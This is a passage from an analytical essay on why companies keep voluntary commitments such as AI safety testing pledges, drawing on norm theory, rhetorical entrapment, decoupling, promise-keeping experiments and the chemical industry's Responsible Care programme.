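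Elster's argument needs a small correction, because for an insincere appeal to work, people only have to believe that others are sincere. For example, ten companies might each test because they think the other nine would disapprove if they stopped, when in fact none would. Bicchieri's definition refers to what people expect of one another, so this could count as a norm even though nobody privately supports it. But it might end if the chief executives told one another what they really thought.

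### A model with three motives

We can make the inference problem more exact with a simple model. A company keeps its promise when

R + L + N ≥ C

R is the reputational gain from complying, including any criticism avoided. L is the expected legal cost avoided, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by its probability. N is the strength of the company's felt obligation, measured as the most it would give up to keep the promise if nothing else were at stake. C is the cost of complying. If we see a company comply, we can conclude only that N is at least C − R − L.

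Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. Alder's N is 6 and Birch's is 0. In the first year L is 2, because a company that skips its tests faces a 10% chance of new regulation that would cost it 20.

| Situation | C | R | L | Compliance shows that N is at least | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 | 4 | 2 | nothing (−1) | tests | tests |
| Journalists lose interest | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | tests | stops |
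| Congress drops the threat of regulation | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | tests | stops |
| Testing delays a lucrative release | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | tests | stops |
| Journalists lose interest and testing delays a release | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 | stops | stops |

We can't infer anything about N from compliance in the first year, because self-interest is enough to cover the cost. We learn something about N only when R or L falls or C rises. In the last row both companies stop complying, although Alder still has a sense of obligation worth 6. A company that breaks its promise under heavy pressure may therefore still have meant it, since the breach shows only that its sense of obligation was smaller than the gap between the cost and its self-interest.

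Two cases Elster describes from Czechoslovakia illustrate the model fairly well. After the fall of Communism, Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the law for the first free elections. Majority voting would have let their movement, Civic Forum, sweep the elections, as Solidarity had done in Poland. They chose a proportional system because they wanted all political tendencies, including the Communists, in the first parliament. C was the large number of seats they gave up, so N was probably substantial, though a sceptic could reply that a reputation for fairness was worth a lot to a new government.

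The second case is from 1992, when the Czech parliament provided for a Senate in the new constitution. Observers widely saw this as an offer of seats to Czech members of the Federal Assembly in exchange for their votes to dissolve the federation. After the vote, deputies in the Czech parliament went back on the offer because they didn't want rivals for attention. Three years later there was still no date for Senate elections. Once the federal members had voted, they had nothing left to bargain with, so the deputies had little self-interested reason to keep the promise.

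The model is incomplete in an important way because it treats obligation as one more quantity to add up, as someone committed to the logic of consequences would. Hurd argues that a company that has internalised a rule has changed its idea of its interests, and so sees no conflict between interest and duty. Such a company might not recognise N as a cost it was willing to bear.

The motives may also affect one another. Hurd reports that research on organisations commonly finds that coercion breeds resentment and makes people less likely to comply later without it. Suppose a heavy-handed inspector raises L from 2 to 4 but reduces Alder's N from 6 to 2. Alder complies easily while the inspector stays and testing costs 5. When the inspector leaves, L falls back to 2. If a lucrative release then raises C to 10, Alder's total is only 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and it stops testing. Without the visit, the total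 would have been 12 and Alder would have kept testing.

R also depends on what other companies believe. Suppose ten companies have made the pledge, six sincerely and four cynically, and each sincere company's disapproval adds 0.5 to a violator's R. With C at 5 and L at 2, a cynical company complies only if R is at least 3. Six sincere companies provide exactly that, so all ten comply. If one sincere company becomes cynical, R for the cynical companies falls to 2.5 and all five of them stop testing, which cuts compliance from 100% to 50%. These numbers are chosen to make the effect dramatic, but the general point doesn't depend on them. Self-interested compliance can be a real part of a norm and still depend on a core of members who comply for other reasons.

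### What a pledge reveals about its signer

Signing a pledge reliably shows that a company is sincere only if an insincere company would lose more than it gained by signing, while a sincere one would still benefit. Economists call a signal that meets this condition a separating signal.

Suppose signing brings a gain of 8 in good press and customers' trust. Alder would test with or without a pledge, so signing costs it only 1, for paperwork. Birch can sign and test, or it can sign, skip the tests and risk exposure, which would cost it 20. It will choose whichever option costs less, and will sign if that cost is below 8.

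| Conditions | Cost to Birch of signing and testing | Expected cost of signing and not testing | What Birch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks (10% chance of exposure) | 5 | 2 | signs and doesn't test |
| External auditor (50% chance of exposure) | 5 | 10 | signs and tests |
| External auditor and more expensive tests | 9 | 10 | doesn't sign |

A signature distinguishes Alder from Birch only in the third row, where Birch doesn't sign and tests nothing. In the second row, signing is no evidence of sincerity, but the pledge does get Birch to test, so someone who wants safer models might prefer that row. A pledge that is good at revealing motives may thus be worse at changing conduct, and people who design pledges should decide which they want.

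The calculation also assumes that the two companies differ only in sincerity. A very large company with an idle testing team might not believe in the pledge but still find it as cheap as Alder does. The pledge would then separate companies with spare capacity from companies without it. If the public learns that half the signatories are insincere, a signature should earn less than 8.

### How an insincere promise can come to bind

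Even a company that signs a pledge only for the press coverage can end up with more to lose by not complying. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, point out that people condemn a mismatch between words and deeds even when they wouldn't condemn either one alone. In such judgements, good words don't make up for bad actions. So a company that never promised to test may attract only mild criticism for not testing, while one that promised will also be accused of hypocrisy. If Birch's R is 1 without a pledge and that accusation would add 3, the pledge raises R to 4. With L at 2 and C at 5, this is enough to make Birch test.

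Elster calls a related effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele explains in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* that Elster developed the idea from the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. Speakers who cared only about their own interests still had reason to argue from impartial principles, because this was the way to win over neutral listeners.

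The principles then limited what they could ask for. Elster, in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), identifies two constraints. Under the consistency constraint, a speaker who has used a principle when it helped is penalized for dropping it when it hurts. Under the imperfection constraint, a principle that fits the speaker's interests too perfectly will convince nobody. If Birch proposes a testing rule that exempts every model it makes, its rivals will notice, so it has to propose a broader rule, which will probably cover some of its own models.

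These constraints are weaker when there are many principles to choose from. Elster himself estimates that in wage bargaining the number of plausible-sounding norms is "well into three figures", so any competent group could find one that supports its claim. Ambiguous wording also weakens the constraints. Damele recounts that in Italy's Constituent Assembly of 1946 and 1947, Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make marriage indissoluble and Communists did not. They agreed to call the family a "natural society", which each side could interpret as it liked, so it would be hard to accuse either of inconsistency.

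#### Rhetorical entrapment

The best-known case of an organisation constrained by its own past statements is the eastward enlargement of the European Union. In the early 1990s only three of the twelve member states (Britain, Denmark and Germany) wanted an early and firm commitment to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. The poorer members expected to lose subsidies to the newcomers, and without reforms, enlargement would have required the EU budget to grow by between a fifth and two-thirds. The candidates had little bargaining power, since they accounted for at most about 5% of members' external trade on average, while the EU accounted for roughly 40% to 65% of theirs. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened negotiations with five of them.

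*The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) explains why reluctant members accepted enlargement by rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on norms. The Community had described itself since its foundation as a union of Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted this description to the reluctant members, who couldn't openly oppose enlargement without damaging their credibility. These members didn't change their minds about the costs, but they stopped objecting, which was enough for enlargement to proceed. The supporters also had selfish motives. Scholars generally attribute Britain's enthusiasm to the Conservative government's hope that a larger Community would be less closely integrated.

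Critics can hold a reluctant party to a standard only if it endorsed the standard earlier, sincerely or not, and cares about its standing in the group. The standard must also be clear, or the party can reinterpret it, call it irrelevant or appeal to a competing norm. The signatories of the White House Accord said they would keep its promises whether or not anyone required it. Critics can quote that statement, but it helps them only where a promise is specific.

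Schimmelfennig relies mostly on public speeches and documents, and he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of what the reluctant governments were thinking. His main indicator is that they fell silent, which governments can do for other reasons. The choice of candidates fits his account reasonably well, since all five had top ratings for political rights from the monitoring organisation Freedom House. Lithuania had equally good ratings for political rights and civil liberties but wasn't among them, apparently because its economy was weaker. Some scholars also think self-interest explains more of the enlargement than he allows.

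Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, reassess the theory after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and find strong overall support for it, with some important limits. Ulrich Sedelmeier, one of the contributors, compiled a dataset of vetoes against countries seeking to join the EU or NATO. Only some of the vetoes that looked illegitimate contradicted the theory, whose success depends on how far members feel bound by the group's norms. Another contributor, Sandra Lavenex, points to the EU's treatment of non-European refugees, where members still use the language of human rights while their policies depart from it. This case is difficult for the theory because human rights are central to how the EU describes itself, so if using such language reliably constrained members, it should have done so here.

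#### From concessions to commitments

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink describe a longer version of the process, the "spiral model", which has five phases. First, a government represses its opponents. When campaigners abroad publicise the abuses, it denies that outsiders have the right to judge it. As pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few well-known prisoners. It then accepts the norm officially, by ratifying treaties and changing its laws. Finally, it generally complies with the norm.

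The third phase matters most for insincere promises. The government makes concessions to relieve pressure, but these give local activists more room to organise, and officials who have conceded the principle end up arguing about details. A government can still stall or return to repression if the pressure eases. The book tests the model on eleven countries. The model is harder to apply to a company, which has no domestic opposition in the ordinary sense. Its employees are probably the nearest equivalent, because they can quote its promises at internal meetings and are expensive to replace.

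Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen apply a similar idea to companies' talk about corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). They reject the assumption that such talk is superficial and that only action counts. In their view, a gap between words and deeds isn't necessarily bad, because announcing an ideal can stimulate improvement even if the company doesn't fully live up to it. On this account, if a company promised only what it already did, its promise would be honest but would give nobody a reason to demand more.

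This is plausible, but if we excuse every gap as an aspiration, a company can remain in the aspirational stage forever. We need some way to tell a gap that is closing from one the company does not intend to close. An aspiration is easier to check if it has a date and a named person responsible for it.

### When talk replaces action

Sociologists have a less hopeful account of the same gap. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies because outsiders expect them, and then protect their everyday work by keeping it separate from the policies, which is called decoupling. Birch would be decoupling if it published a testing policy and appointed a head of testing but let its engineers release models exactly as before. The promise would then be a substitute for action, because outsiders would see the policy and stop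 asking, and the pressure that might have changed Birch's conduct would disappear.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, add a second kind of decoupling. Meyer and Rowan described policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't carry out its policy. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the activity has little to do with the purpose. For example, Birch might run every promised test and publish every result even though the tests can't detect the dangers that led people to ask for them. Bromley and Powell expect this second kind to become more common as outside monitoring increases, because auditors can more easily check whether an organisation did something than whether it helped.

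Entrapment, in which a company is shamed into keeping its promise, gives the company an incentive to keep it in the cheapest way that critics will accept. Public commitments also make it harder to change course. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia met in secret partly for this reason. James Madison later said that if they had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have felt bound by consistency to hold their ground. Similarly, a company that has promised to run a particular test may keep running it after its own researchers have found a better one, because dropping it would look like a retreat.

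Decoupling and entrapment can both occur under the same pledge, and which one prevails may depend largely on who is paying attention. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that when managers use aspirational talk mainly to persuade themselves, employees start to scrutinize it. If the managers carry on regardless, tensions build and employees disengage. Improvement requires "agonistic" rhetoric, which leaves room for open disagreement. The article is conceptual and doesn't test these claims, but it suggests that when a company breaks a promise, internal argument about it is a better sign than silence.

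The Equator Principles are an example of self-interest developing into obligation. Under these voluntary rules, launched in 2003, banks assess the social and environmental risks of large projects before lending to them. Campaigners had criticised banks for financing destructive dams, mines and pipelines, and many suspected that the Principles were meant to quieten them. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) examines the stories that people involved told about the Principles. It describes how banks that had adopted the rules largely for show were held to their public statements and gradually built the rules into their work. Because this is a qualitative study of a single standard, it can show how such a change might happen but not how often it does. Banks that lend for decades also have financial reasons to avoid projects that local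 opposition might stop.

### What businesses report about their motives

For *Shades of Green* (2003), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton interviewed managers at 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and compared the mills' pollution records. Regulation had pushed all the mills to improve over the years, but it did less to explain why some went further than the law required. To explain that, the researchers pointed to differences in managers' attitudes and to the mills' "social licence", the managers' term for the continued tolerance of neighbours and campaign groups.

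In the model, the social licence belongs mainly to R, but a mill has to earn it from people who think the mill ought not to pollute their river. Fourteen mills are too few to measure how much each motive contributed. The study has an advantage over most interview research because the researchers could compare what managers said with what the mills discharged.

The same team later surveyed 233 American firms about legal penalties, in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). Only 42% recognised the prominent case in their industry that the researchers had in mind, but 89% could recall some enforcement action against another company, and 63% said they had done something in response to such news. The researchers think most of the firms were already complying for other reasons, so news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that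 they weren't foolish to comply while others cheated. If they are right, the survey is weaker evidence for L than it appears, and law can support a sense of obligation as well as substitute for it. Hurd describes the opposite effect, resentment. Both probably occur, depending on whether people see the penalties as falling on cheats or on themselves.

In *Mixed Motives*, Nielsen and Parker (2012) used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer protection law. They distinguish economic, social (the wish for approval from others) and normative motives, and treat a business as holding a combination of these. That seems more realistic than sorting companies into Alders and Birches. But a survey at one point in time can't show which of a company's motives would be enough on its own to sustain compliance.

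Koep (2018), in *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*, treats statements of intention as a form of action. She interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why*. The professionals thought that these statements prompted action inside their companies and made the companies accountable to outsiders. They are well placed to know, but they also help to produce the statements, so they have a reason to think them useful.

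All of this evidence depends on what people say about themselves. Hurd warns that leaders' accounts of their motives may be biased in either direction, because some want to look like good citizens and others want to look hard-headed. The same manager may stress duty to a researcher and tell shareholders that the policy pays for itself. Fear can distort public statements further. Elster notes that in the French assembly of 1789, radicals insisted on roll-call votes and circulated their opponents' names in Paris, and many delegates spoke and voted against their own convictions.

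People may also be wrong about their own motives. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, cites Tocqueville's observation that political parties act without conviction less often than their critics suppose, because they are good at forming temporary convictions that suit their interests. A director of Birch could sincerely believe in outside testing while it is cheap and then, when it becomes expensive, sincerely conclude that it was never very useful. An honest answer from the director in the first year would then be little help in predicting the second.

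None of this justifies treating self-interest as the default motive. Hurd points out that the claim that people always act from self-interest faces the same problems of evidence, and its supporters usually assume it without testing it. Laboratory experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing incentives while holding other conditions fixed.

Self-reports may be more useful as evidence of what managers expect from one another. A manager who wants to look good has a reason to exaggerate her own company's sense of duty, but less reason to exaggerate her competitors'. If managers at most AI companies said privately that their rivals would think badly of them for releasing an untested model, that would be fairly good evidence of normative expectations, even if what they said about themselves were unreliable.

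## Experiments on promises and on seeing others break rules

In a laboratory, researchers can remove the effects of reputation and law. If nobody could find out whether Birch tested its models, R and L in the compliance model would both be zero, and Birch would test only if its sense of obligation outweighed the cost. Economists have built games that nearly reproduce these conditions. The players are mostly students and the sums are small, so the results are better evidence of what leads people to keep promises than of how often a company would keep one.

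### Whether a costless promise changes conduct

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A chose whether to enter a joint project. Player B, without knowing A's choice, decided whether to do the work, represented by rolling a die.

| Choices | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
| A goes in, B doesn't roll | $0 | $14 |
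| A goes in, B rolls | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

An A who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether B chose not to roll or the roll was unlucky. Rolling costs B $4 and does nothing for B's reputation. A selfish B therefore never rolls, and an A who foresees this stays out. Both then get $5 instead of the $10 each could have expected.

In some sessions B could first send A a nonbinding written message. Without messages, 44% of Bs rolled, and with them 67% did. The share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. When A wrote to B instead, only 39% of Bs rolled, so appeals from the person who needed the help did not increase rolling. When the payoff for staying out was raised to $7 each, messages from B still increased rolling from 25% to 49%.

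Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have sent a promise but didn't. This gap probably overstates the effect of a promise, because students who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise it (a selection effect). Comparing whole sessions with and without messages largely avoids this problem and gives an effect of 22 to 24 percentage points.

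*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a new run of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that the Bs had been performing for the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

The wording of a promise matters more than we might expect. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let students send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing. The students behaved much as they did when nobody could send a message. This suggests that pledges like the White House Accord, whose signatories all put their names to one text, may do little to change conduct. The companies may have argued over the wording, though, which the students couldn't do.

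Promises themselves may not be what makes people cooperate. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters with the same payoffs. Bs rolled 54% of the time when they could write whatever they liked and 52% of the time when they could not mention the experiment. Perhaps people treat someone better after any friendly contact with them. If so, a signing ceremony where rival chief executives talk to one another might do some good regardless of what they sign.

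### Keeping one's word or not letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the wish to avoid letting down someone who is counting on you. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. If B doesn't roll, B believes that A will end up $10 × τ short of what A expected. Multiply this by γ, B's sensitivity to guilt, and B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4

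Suppose B's γ is 0.6. If B thinks A is 50% confident that B will roll, γτ is 0.3 and B keeps the $14. If a promise raises A's confidence to 70%, and B knows this, γτ is 0.42 and B rolls. The promise changes B's choice here only by changing what B thinks A expects.

The players' guesses fit this account. In the $5 sessions with messages from B, Bs who rolled guessed on average that A's confidence was 73%, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 45%. But the choice may explain the guess, because a B who has already decided to roll may assume that A expected it.

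Vanberg (2008) separated the two explanations in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*. He brought 192 students to a laboratory in Jena, Germany, and ran eight rounds, with new pairs in each. Partners exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to make the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's B, but in euros. In half the pairs, it also gave the decider a new partner. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier messages, but the new partner didn't know about the switch.

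A partner who had received a promise therefore expected the same thing whether or not the decider had made the promise. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, deciders should roll equally often in both cases. If people care about keeping their own word, deciders should roll more often when they made the promise themselves. The table shows how often deciders rolled.

| Decider | Original partner | New partner with a promise from someone else | New partner without a promise |
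|---|---|---|---|
| had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Five of the six figures lie between 52% and 56%. Only deciders who faced the person they had made a promise to did noticeably better. Deciders realised that a new partner who had received a promise expected more than one who hadn't, but this didn't change what they did.

This is good evidence that people care about keeping their word, but it doesn't show that they care about nothing else. Charness and Dufwenberg's 2008 experiment mostly supported guilt aversion, with some sign that people also dislike lying. The dispute matters in practice because, if guilt about others' expectations drives promise-keeping, a company can weaken its pledge by teaching the public to expect little, for instance by calling every target an aspiration. Public cynicism would then reduce compliance. If people care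 about their word itself, they would feel bound even if nobody believed them.

Vanberg's switched deciders also resemble a new chief executive whose predecessor promised safety tests that the public still expects. The students treated an inherited promise as though it didn't exist. The comparison is loose, since a chief executive speaks for the company that made the promise, while the students had no such tie to the stranger who made theirs. Still, it would be sensible to ask new executives to repeat their company's pledges in their own names.

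### Promises made by teams

Companies usually make promises through committees. Nielsen and colleagues ran the Santa Barbara game at Ohio State University with both individuals and teams of two. Teammates chatted anonymously by computer and had to agree on each message and choice. Each teammate received the full payoff, so teams had the same incentives as individuals. Everyone played five rounds, always against strangers.

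| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| B rolls, no messages allowed | 26% | 21% |
| B rolls, messages allowed | 45% | 26% |
| B sends a clear promise to roll | 57% | 56% |
| B keeps a clear promise | 60% | 27% |
| A's expected payoff from trusting a clear promise | $6.00 | $2.70 |

Teams made promises as readily as individuals but kept them less than half as often. Since staying out paid $5, trusting a promise was profitable when it came from an individual but not when it came from a team. Teams in A's position still went in 53% of the time, and some said in their chats that they were willing to take a chance on the $12.

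One possible explanation is loyalty, since a team member who rolls gives away a teammate's money as well. The researchers tested this in sessions where one member made every decision and a silent partner received the same payoff. If loyalty were the explanation, these deciders should have behaved like the teams. Instead, they rolled 61% of the time, or 65% after a team-building exercise, more often than individuals playing alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the deciders didn't want to look selfish to a partner who could guess from the payoff what they had done.

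The researchers conclude that discussion gives people support for acting selfishly. In the chats, the usual argument for not rolling was that it paid more, and the teammate usually agreed. Of the teams that chose not to roll, 54% had decided this before they wrote their message in the first round, and 36% of those sent a clear promise to roll anyway. One pair wondered whether this made them bad people and decided that it was "worth the guilt". The teams also seem to have known that others believed them. In the sessions where the researchers asked, B teams estimated A's confidence at 58%, close to the 63% that individuals gave. If guilt aversion alone explained their choices, teams and individuals should have behaved similarly, unless talking to a teammate makes guilt easier to bear.

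Discussion didn't always have this effect. In one team, one member wanted to take the money but agreed to roll after the other called it "super slimy" to cheat people who had trusted them. An objector inside a company might change colleagues' minds in the same way.

Two students with a minute to decide are a poor model of a board, because they keep no records, employ no compliance officer and will never hear from the people they cheated. Still, Nielsen and colleagues make a fair point against the idea, encouraged by Charness and Dufwenberg's results, that one-off deals need fewer formal contracts than economists had thought. That inference looks unsafe for organisations.

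### What people do when they see others break a rule

A company also has to decide how to interpret its rivals' conduct. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) used a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. They gave dictators information suggesting that other dictators were selfish or fair, or that others approved of selfishness or fairness. When the two conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what others did predicted their choices. Their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for beliefs about what others did.

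If these results carry over to companies, a company that hears all its rivals praise outside testing but then learns that most of them skip it will probably skip it too. This prediction fits Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, tracked norm compliance over repeated rounds with 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student chose a charity, such as UNICEF, and started every round with $10 for themselves and $10 for the charity. They could give some of their own money, take some of the charity's or leave both amounts unchanged. Separate surveys found that people regarded taking as wrong, but between 42% and 45% of the students took money in the first round.

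The students then played nineteen more rounds in groups of two or four. Those who saw nothing of what the others did hardly changed their giving. Those who saw every group member's past choices left the charity with an average of $2.19 less per round than in the first round. The drop was only $0.75 among those who also learned whether each member had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series.

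The researchers estimated how students responded to the previous round. The table applies their estimates to a case where the other group members gave or took an average of $2.

| What the others did | Effect on a student's donation, choices only | Effect when students also saw the baseball answers |
|---|---|---|
| took $2 | −$0.48 | −$0.24 |
| gave $2 | no significant effect | +$0.40 |

Strangers followed bad examples but not good ones. Bicchieri and colleagues think that unless people feel they belong with those who set a good example, they ignore it because following it is expensive. Compliance eroded most in groups where only half the members had given the same answer. However, no students saw meaningless information in place of the baseball answers, so the extra information may itself have had some effect.

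Another experiment by the same team found that repeatedly seeing others take money could also make people judge taking less harshly. A breach can therefore weaken a norm in two ways, by changing what people expect others to do and by changing what they think others will condemn. Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo, however, found in a dictator game with 850 participants that peers strongly influenced what people thought was fair but had little influence on how much they shared. Opinions about a pledge might thus decline well before compliance does, or without compliance declining at all.

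Publicising a broken pledge makes the next breach more damaging to a company's reputation, but it also shows every other company that a rival has broken the rule. If three companies out of ten missed their safety tests and seven passed, and companies respond like the strangers in Pennsylvania, the three will have more influence. Critics could probably help by making the seven just as visible and presenting them as the violators' peers.

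People make little effort to find out what others do or approve of. In *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri, 2012), most dictators looked at this information when it was free, but more than 80% refused to pay even a very small cost for it. Companies have commercial reasons to watch their competitors, so this result probably applies less to them than to customers and employees.

### Fines and penalties

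A small penalty meant to stop this erosion can make it worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late pickups there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. They may also have concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The evidence comes from ten centres in one city, and a much larger fine would presumably have reduced lateness. But it suggests that a company charged a token amount for a missing safety report could treat the charge as the price of not reporting.

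Who chooses the penalty seems to matter. In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), groups of eight drew on a shared resource that lost value if they overused it. Some groups could pay to fine one another but couldn't talk, and the expense of the fines used up much of what they gained. Talking helped considerably even without fines. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines did best, and few of their members broke the agreement.

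Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, studied fines too small to make contributing to a common fund worthwhile for a selfish player. Such a fine had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose markedly when the group had voted for it. When a group votes for the fine, its members learn that the others probably mean to contribute, which changes their empirical expectations. There may also be a selection effect, because cooperative groups are more likely to vote for fines.

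### From students to competing companies

These percentages can't be used to forecast what companies will do. With no messages and nearly identical payoffs, 44% of players rolled in California, 26% in Ohio and 51% in Jena, although communication made individuals more cooperative in all three places. Breaking a promise also gained a student only four dollars or euros, and in the charity experiment only one student per session received money for a decision. We can't infer from this what people would do if keeping a promise meant their company lost a year's lead over a rival.

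In other ways, the laboratory gave people less reason to keep promises than ordinary business does. The players met once, in secret, and had no reputation to protect. Companies deal with the same regulators, customers and staff for years, so they will often keep a promise out of self-interest that the Ohio teams would have broken.

Competition probably works in the opposite direction. In the charity experiment, one student's taking didn't affect any other student's earnings, and norm compliance still fell. But if one AI company skips its tests and releases a model early, its rivals may lose customers. Suppose Alder's reputation, legal risk and sense of obligation add up to 12, as they did in the first year, and testing costs it 5. If a rival's early release would cost Alder another 8 in lost sales while it finishes testing, the total cost is 13, which exceeds 12, so Alder stops testing even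 though its sense of obligation hasn't changed. This risk is one reason for a company to make its pledge conditional on what competitors do.

A small number of signatories may not protect a pledge either, since groups of two and groups of four behaved alike in the Pennsylvania experiment. It could matter more whether leading AI companies see one another as peers or mainly as opponents, which experiments with students can't settle.

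Shareholders are the hardest to classify. They resemble the silent partners in Ohio, who shared the decider's payoff and whose presence seems to have made deciders more honest. But large shareholders can speak, and one who asks the board why it is delaying a profitable release is acting like the teammates in the chats. A company's lawyers could also have either effect, depending on whether the board asks them what the pledge requires or how to get out of it.

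## Pledges in other industries and in human rights treaties

Companies and governments decide for themselves whether to sign a pledge, and those that sign usually differed from the others beforehand. This selection effect can make a useless pledge look successful or a useful one look harmful. Experiments can avoid it by choosing at random who gets the chance to make a promise, but without that option, much of the statistical research on pledges is designed to correct for it.

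### How to compare signatories with everyone else

Suppose some chemical companies pledge to cut pollution and others don't. The table shows the average pollution from their plants, in tonnes a year.

| | Year before the pledge | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Non-signatories | 100 | 80 | −20 |

Companies that signed the pledge now pollute 20 tonnes less than other companies and have cut their pollution by a quarter, but neither figure shows that the pledge worked. The signatories already polluted 20 tonnes less before they signed, and the other companies cut their pollution by the same number of tonnes without signing. Economists therefore subtract the non-signatories' change from the signatories' change, a method called difference-in-differences, which gives an effect of zero here.

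The method assumes that without the pledge both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if a company signs because it has already ordered cleaner equipment, since its pollution would have fallen anyway. Researchers can also match each signatory with a non-signatory of similar size, industry and past pollution. But they can match companies only on recorded data, which doesn't show whether a board thinks like Alder's or like Birch's.

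Both methods also assume that the pledge has no effect on companies that didn't sign it. But people apply norms to non-signatories too, so if a pledge created a strong norm across an industry, both groups might improve equally and the estimated effect would again be zero. These comparisons are therefore better at measuring the effect of signing than the pledge's effect on the whole industry.

### Responsible Care

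In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, which was already unpopular. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members ratified in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

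King and Lenox describe the American version in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to do but not how much pollution they had to eliminate. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it set its own target, and King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed annual self-assessments that no outsider had to check. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

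King and Lenox also explain why such a programme might turn into public relations. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their shared reputation, so their association could help them by changing what the public thought, whether or not pollution fell. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch, by contrast, are protecting the fish they depend on.

#### Who joined and whether they improved

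King and Lenox studied pollution from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

The firms that joined were larger than the others, concentrated more on chemicals, and were better known, judging by which names business students recognised. They were also dirtier than similar firms. A firm with a poor record had more to learn from the other members, and more need to be able to say, after an accident or in a lawsuit, that it had been following accepted practice. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might only have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

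Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, this gap was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither test showed any sign that membership helped.

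The toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to firms outside it. If so, the programme helped to spread a standard that its own members were slower than other firms to follow. Other changes in the 1990s, such as new regulations, could also have affected non-members more.

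#### Correcting for selection

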